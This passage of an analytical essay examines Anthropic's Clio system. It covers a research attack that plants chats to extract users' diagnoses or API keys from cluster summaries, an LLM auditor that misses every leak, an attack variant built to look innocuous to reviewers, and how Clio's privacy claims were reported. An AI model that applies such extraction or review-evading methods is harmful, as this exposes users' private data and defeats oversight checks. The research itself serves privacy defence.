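Annamalai and colleagues tested the auditor separately. From copies of Clio built on four model families, they collected 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the top score of 5. Replacing the weaker auditors with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not help. In its explanations, the auditor wrote that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common attributes.

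Each of those explanations is reasonable on its own. Thousands of people could match a description of a middle-aged man with a history of lung cancer, and most readers would learn nothing about any of them. The attacker learns something because they built the cluster around one man. An auditor given only the description can't account for that, and a better model would have the same problem. The 98% accuracy from 2024 is compatible with the zero out of 163 because the 2024 test used inserted details that identify people by themselves.

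The researchers also tried the attack on more clearly secret information. They wrote 100 programming requests that each contained a random 24-character API key, which works like a password for software, and extracted the key from 56 of them. The result is less alarming because the target's own message asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which few real users would do, and because the test left out the auditor, which might well have caught a key.

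Urania did better against the medical attack. At ε = 25, the cautious attacker's precision against the Claude version fell from 100% to 48%, because the noise often put an unrelated disease in the description. As a formal guarantee, ε = 25 is nearly worthless, since it allows a factor of about 72 billion, but in practice the noise made the attacker's answers unreliable, which the auditor had not done. At ε = 50, precision was 65%.

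### Whether the attack is practical

Anthropic argues that the attack is impractical. It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker doesn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers will ask. The planted chats must also be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster, and get past both automated and human review.

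Sampling is the biggest obstacle to the attack. In the experiments, the target's chat was always in the data. If Clio sampled one chat in 100, the target's chat would have a 1% chance of being included, and the attacker would need to plant about 100 times as many chats to get the same number into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues answer that an attacker can plant more. In a test with 100,000 chats, 1,000 planted ones joined the target's cluster for 9% of targets, compared with 5% for 49 planted ones. But Clio gives Sonnet only 50 summaries from each cluster, so the target's would be among them about one time in 20. The chance of both happening is less than half a percent, even if the target's chat is in the sample.

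The obstacles that depend on review are less convincing. The auditor failed its test, and the researchers built a version of the attack whose cluster descriptions look innocuous. Against the Claude copy, this version produced answers for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the obvious version. Its descriptions still contained an age, gender or symptom 14.6% of the time. The researchers did not measure whether a human reviewer would let them through.

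Anthropic's assessment therefore looks right for an outsider with one target and one attempt. It is weaker for someone who can keep trying, because the cautious attacker loses little by failing and knows when an attempt has worked. The paper also describes an outsider working with a curious employee who can see Clio's results but not the chats. The audit did not cover this form of internal use.

Small studies are riskier too. Annamalai and colleagues call runs on 1,000 or 10,000 chats inherently unsafe. Anthropic's published samples are much larger, but Clio lets an analyst narrow a sample to one subject before clustering. Narrowing to medical chats, for example, would remove most unrelated conversations but keep the target's and the planted ones, so the number left after screening probably matters more than the number sampled. The higher minimums that Anthropic planned after the Imperial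 audit would make an attacker create more accounts and plant more chats.

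## How Clio was cited as reassurance and as evidence of surveillance

Anthropic's promise that staff see only topics applies to research use of Clio. When Clio is used for safety, authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and open the chats. Public statements about Clio, including some of Anthropic's, often leave out this distinction.

### Where the limit to research use drops out

The help page gives the best account. Anthropic's promise there that staff get no access to raw conversations applies only when the company uses Clio "for research purposes" or to study product use in aggregate. Anthropic explains in the last paragraph that staff can link the results of safety runs to accounts. Anyone who reads to the end gets an accurate picture, except that Anthropic also says its testing validated that research outputs contain no identifiable private information. Its 2024 tests were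 too small to establish that, and the CLIOPATRA attack has since extracted diagnoses from a copy of the system.

The launch post gives the same facts in a less helpful order. Near the top, Tamkin and colleagues write, without qualification, that "only the higher-level clusters are visible to human analysts". The post mentions the review of individual accounts much further down, in a passage on safety systems, and the use of API traffic in a footnote. A reader who stopped early would conclude that nobody at Anthropic can trace a cluster to a person.

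The post's comparison with Google Trends also fits only research use, where an analyst looks up how common a topic is and never learns who raised it. Nobody can use Google Trends to find the people who searched for something and close their accounts, which is roughly what Trust and Safety does with Clio. The comparison also offers no reassurance about storage, because Google Trends depends on Google recording searches, just as Clio depends on chats that Anthropic has already stored.

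By 2026 Anthropic was citing Clio to reassure people about other work. In a post on X on 30 April, Anthropic (2026) stated that it had "collected and analyzed" all the data in a study with its "privacy-preserving tool", and linked to Clio's launch post. The X post doesn't mention the limit to research use, but this matters little because a usage study is normally research use. The word "collected" is more misleading, because Clio analyses chats that Anthropic holds anyway and so does nothing to reduce what the company stores.

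The press mostly repeated the promise of anonymity without its exception. Five days after the launch, Axios, in *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), reported that Clio "anonymizes and aggregates all of the data it ingests". The article was about catching abusers, the one use where that promise doesn't hold. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases*, shortened the comparison to "Anthropic's Google Trends" and wrote that all user data is anonymised and aggregated. That claim is accurate enough for an article about popular uses, but too broad as a description of Clio.

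DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, made a different mistake in its article *What LLM Users Want*, which described the main study as an analysis of a million "anonymized conversations". Claude processed the full chats and left out private details as it summarised them. This difference matters to anyone who objects to a model processing their chats at all.

These outlets were condensing what Anthropic had written near the top of its post, so the company is partly responsible for the error. Willison, writing on launch day, was more careful and described the removal of private details as an aim. But his post also covers only research use. It quotes a member of the Clio team who was "very confident" about privacy because the team was so far removed from the underlying conversations. An analyst looking at a map of topics is that far removed, but the Trust and Safety staff who investigated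 the spam accounts were not.

### What Anthropic conceded in 2024

In the Clio paper, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that some users might perceive "the existence of a system like Clio" as invasive, and that this could erode trust in AI assistants. Their main response was to describe the tool publicly instead of building it in secret, and to publish findings even where these might help competitors. This openness answers the charge of secrecy well, but it gives users no say in whether Clio summarises their chats.

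The paper also raises the risk that aggregated data can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying any individual. Suppose a study found that speakers of a minority language often asked how to get around their government's internet filter. That finding could bring trouble on all of them. The aggregation threshold doesn't protect against this, because the harm comes from a finding about many people. Tamkin and colleagues considered such violations unlikely based on their privacy evaluations, but those evaluations scored whether text could identify a person or a small group.

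Anthropic listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography among the safeguards against misuse. That restriction may no longer hold, since Anthropic's 2026 study of election questions gave a figure for US conversations.

While developing Clio, the team consulted experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties. As a result, it expanded its tests in other languages and explained the privacy mechanisms more clearly. Government access to data also came up in the discussions, but the paper mentions it only in passing.

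A government can demand stored chats from any company that has them, with or without Clio, but such a demand would usually start from a known account. A Clio run for safety purposes can start from a topic and lead to the accounts that discussed it, which would be much more useful to an official who has no suspect yet. Tamkin and colleagues do not report any government request for such a search. The technical protections that would prevent one are turned off in safety runs, so users have to rely on Anthropic's access rules.

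Clio would be a poor tool for watching one person because it finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. The classifiers that scan individual chats are much closer to what people usually mean by surveillance.

### Few critics name Clio

Casey Newton covered Clio in his newsletter Platformer in December 2024, and the blog post *Clio - Claude's Own Conscience* (2024) quotes several passages of the article. Newton began with accounts that were generating search-engine spam. They had apparently worded their prompts to get past Anthropic's normal filters and "might have gotten away with it". Platformer's readers therefore knew from the start that Anthropic used Clio to catch people.

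In the same passages, Newton explains that Clio leaves out rarely discussed topics and checks its summaries for personal information. The paper confirms that both protections apply when Clio is used for research. But Anthropic turns them off for investigations like the one into spammers that opens the article, and a reader of those passages would probably assume they had applied there too.

According to a short summary, Best of AI's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* (2024), Newton's article also raised concerns about privacy and about other companies using similar tools to analyse consumer behaviour. The paper supports the second concern. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are not new and that several companies and researchers had built similar systems in the year before. Another company could also copy Clio's method without its privacy protections. Tamkin and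 colleagues argue that the real question is whether it is ethical to apply these techniques to conversations with AI assistants, and that Clio's privacy protections and benefit to society justify it.

Little other criticism names Clio. One early reader, commenting on the paper through the annotation service Hypothesis (2024), responded to the statement that Clio processes raw chats in a secure private environment by asking, "what is this 'secure environment'?" The question is reasonable because authorised staff can open individual records in that environment. But the idea that Clio proves that Anthropic reads people's chats does not seem to have spread widely. Most complaints about how the company handles data concern how long it keeps chats and whether it trains on them.

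Sloan's essay "Claude is listening" is a good example, though it never mentions Clio. Sloan asks how Anthropic noticed the hacking campaign, and answers that the company records everything and keeps it for at least 30 days. Anthropic's retention rules broadly support this. Sloan found it jarring that this applied to Claude Code. People expect tracking from a web app, but Sloan was not yet used to having a command line monitored.

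Sloan ends the essay by wondering what the classifiers might pick out by mistake, "political work, maybe". Sloan offers no evidence, but Tamkin and colleagues found false alarms when they checked the classifiers in late 2024. These included harmless programming questions, and the launch post adds web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically). Anthropic removed accounts for ordinary political campaigning that year.

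Those checks were done a year before Sloan wrote and used chats from Claude.ai, so they can't show how the classifiers treat Claude Code, but they do provide some evidence for the worry.

### The training promise that disappeared

The launch post originally contained a second reassurance, about training. In a copy from 28 June 2025, Tamkin and colleagues write that "our Claude models are not trained on user conversations by default". They then present Clio as a way for Anthropic to study usage while protecting privacy. A reader would have understood the post to promise both that analysts see only topics and that chats stay out of training unless the user agrees.

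Anthropic changed its consumer terms on 28 August 2025. The technology news site The Stack reported that the company would now train on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless users opted out, and would keep the data for five years. Users did have a choice, as Anthropic said, but the old sentence was no longer true. The new terms did not cover business, government, education or API services.

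Employees who use a personal account at work can still put their employer's information under the consumer terms. Those chats may then be available for training and for Clio's usage studies, whatever the employer has agreed with Anthropic. The Stack quoted Alistair Paterson, chief executive of the security company Harmonic Security, as saying he sees "a huge amount" of personal account use even at organisations with enterprise licences.

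The newer version of the launch post, which also announces the August 2026 renaming, omits the clause about training. Tamkin and colleagues had mentioned training and the protection of users' data in the same sentence, and only the part about data protection remains. A notice above the text gives the title of the new terms and the date, 28 August 2025. The description of Clio and its privacy protections is essentially unchanged.

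Anthropic was right to remove a statement that had become false, and the notice points to the reason. But the notice consists of a title and a date, so readers without an older copy cannot tell that the post once made a promise about training. Anyone who cites the original post today as evidence of Anthropic's training policy is quoting a rule that no longer applies.

In the interview that Willison quoted, the Clio team said it does not use the actual conversations to make Claude refuse less often. The new terms don't contradict that statement, but consumer chats can now be used in training without Clio's involvement.

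Opting out of training does not appear to keep someone's chats out of Clio. In its account of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic mentions users' consent to data use only as a condition for the Claude Code conversations. The Claude.ai conversations in the Stanford and Oxford studies may therefore have included chats from people who had opted out of training. A user could easily mistake the training setting, which controls only one use of a chat, for a general privacy setting.

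### Two stories from July 2026

In July 2026, two reports about a tracker in Claude Code added to the suspicion that Anthropic monitors its users. Malwarebytes reported in *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) that a researcher had found a hidden channel in Claude Code that encoded where a user's traffic was going. According to the AI-generated summary in *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the code allegedly singled out users in China or behind Chinese proxies and put that information into their prompts. The tracker is a different mechanism from Clio and a better example of covert monitoring, because Anthropic had published a description of Clio but had not disclosed the tracker.

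Later that month, 404 Media reported in *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* that strangers could find Claude users' chats through a search engine. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) explained that only chats users had shared through a link were affected, though some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The share button makes a copy of the chat at its own web address, and Clio had no part in the exposure. Anthropic responded that people who share a conversation are making it publicly accessible. When Nolan wrote, the search that had revealed the chats no longer worked, but many of the links still did.
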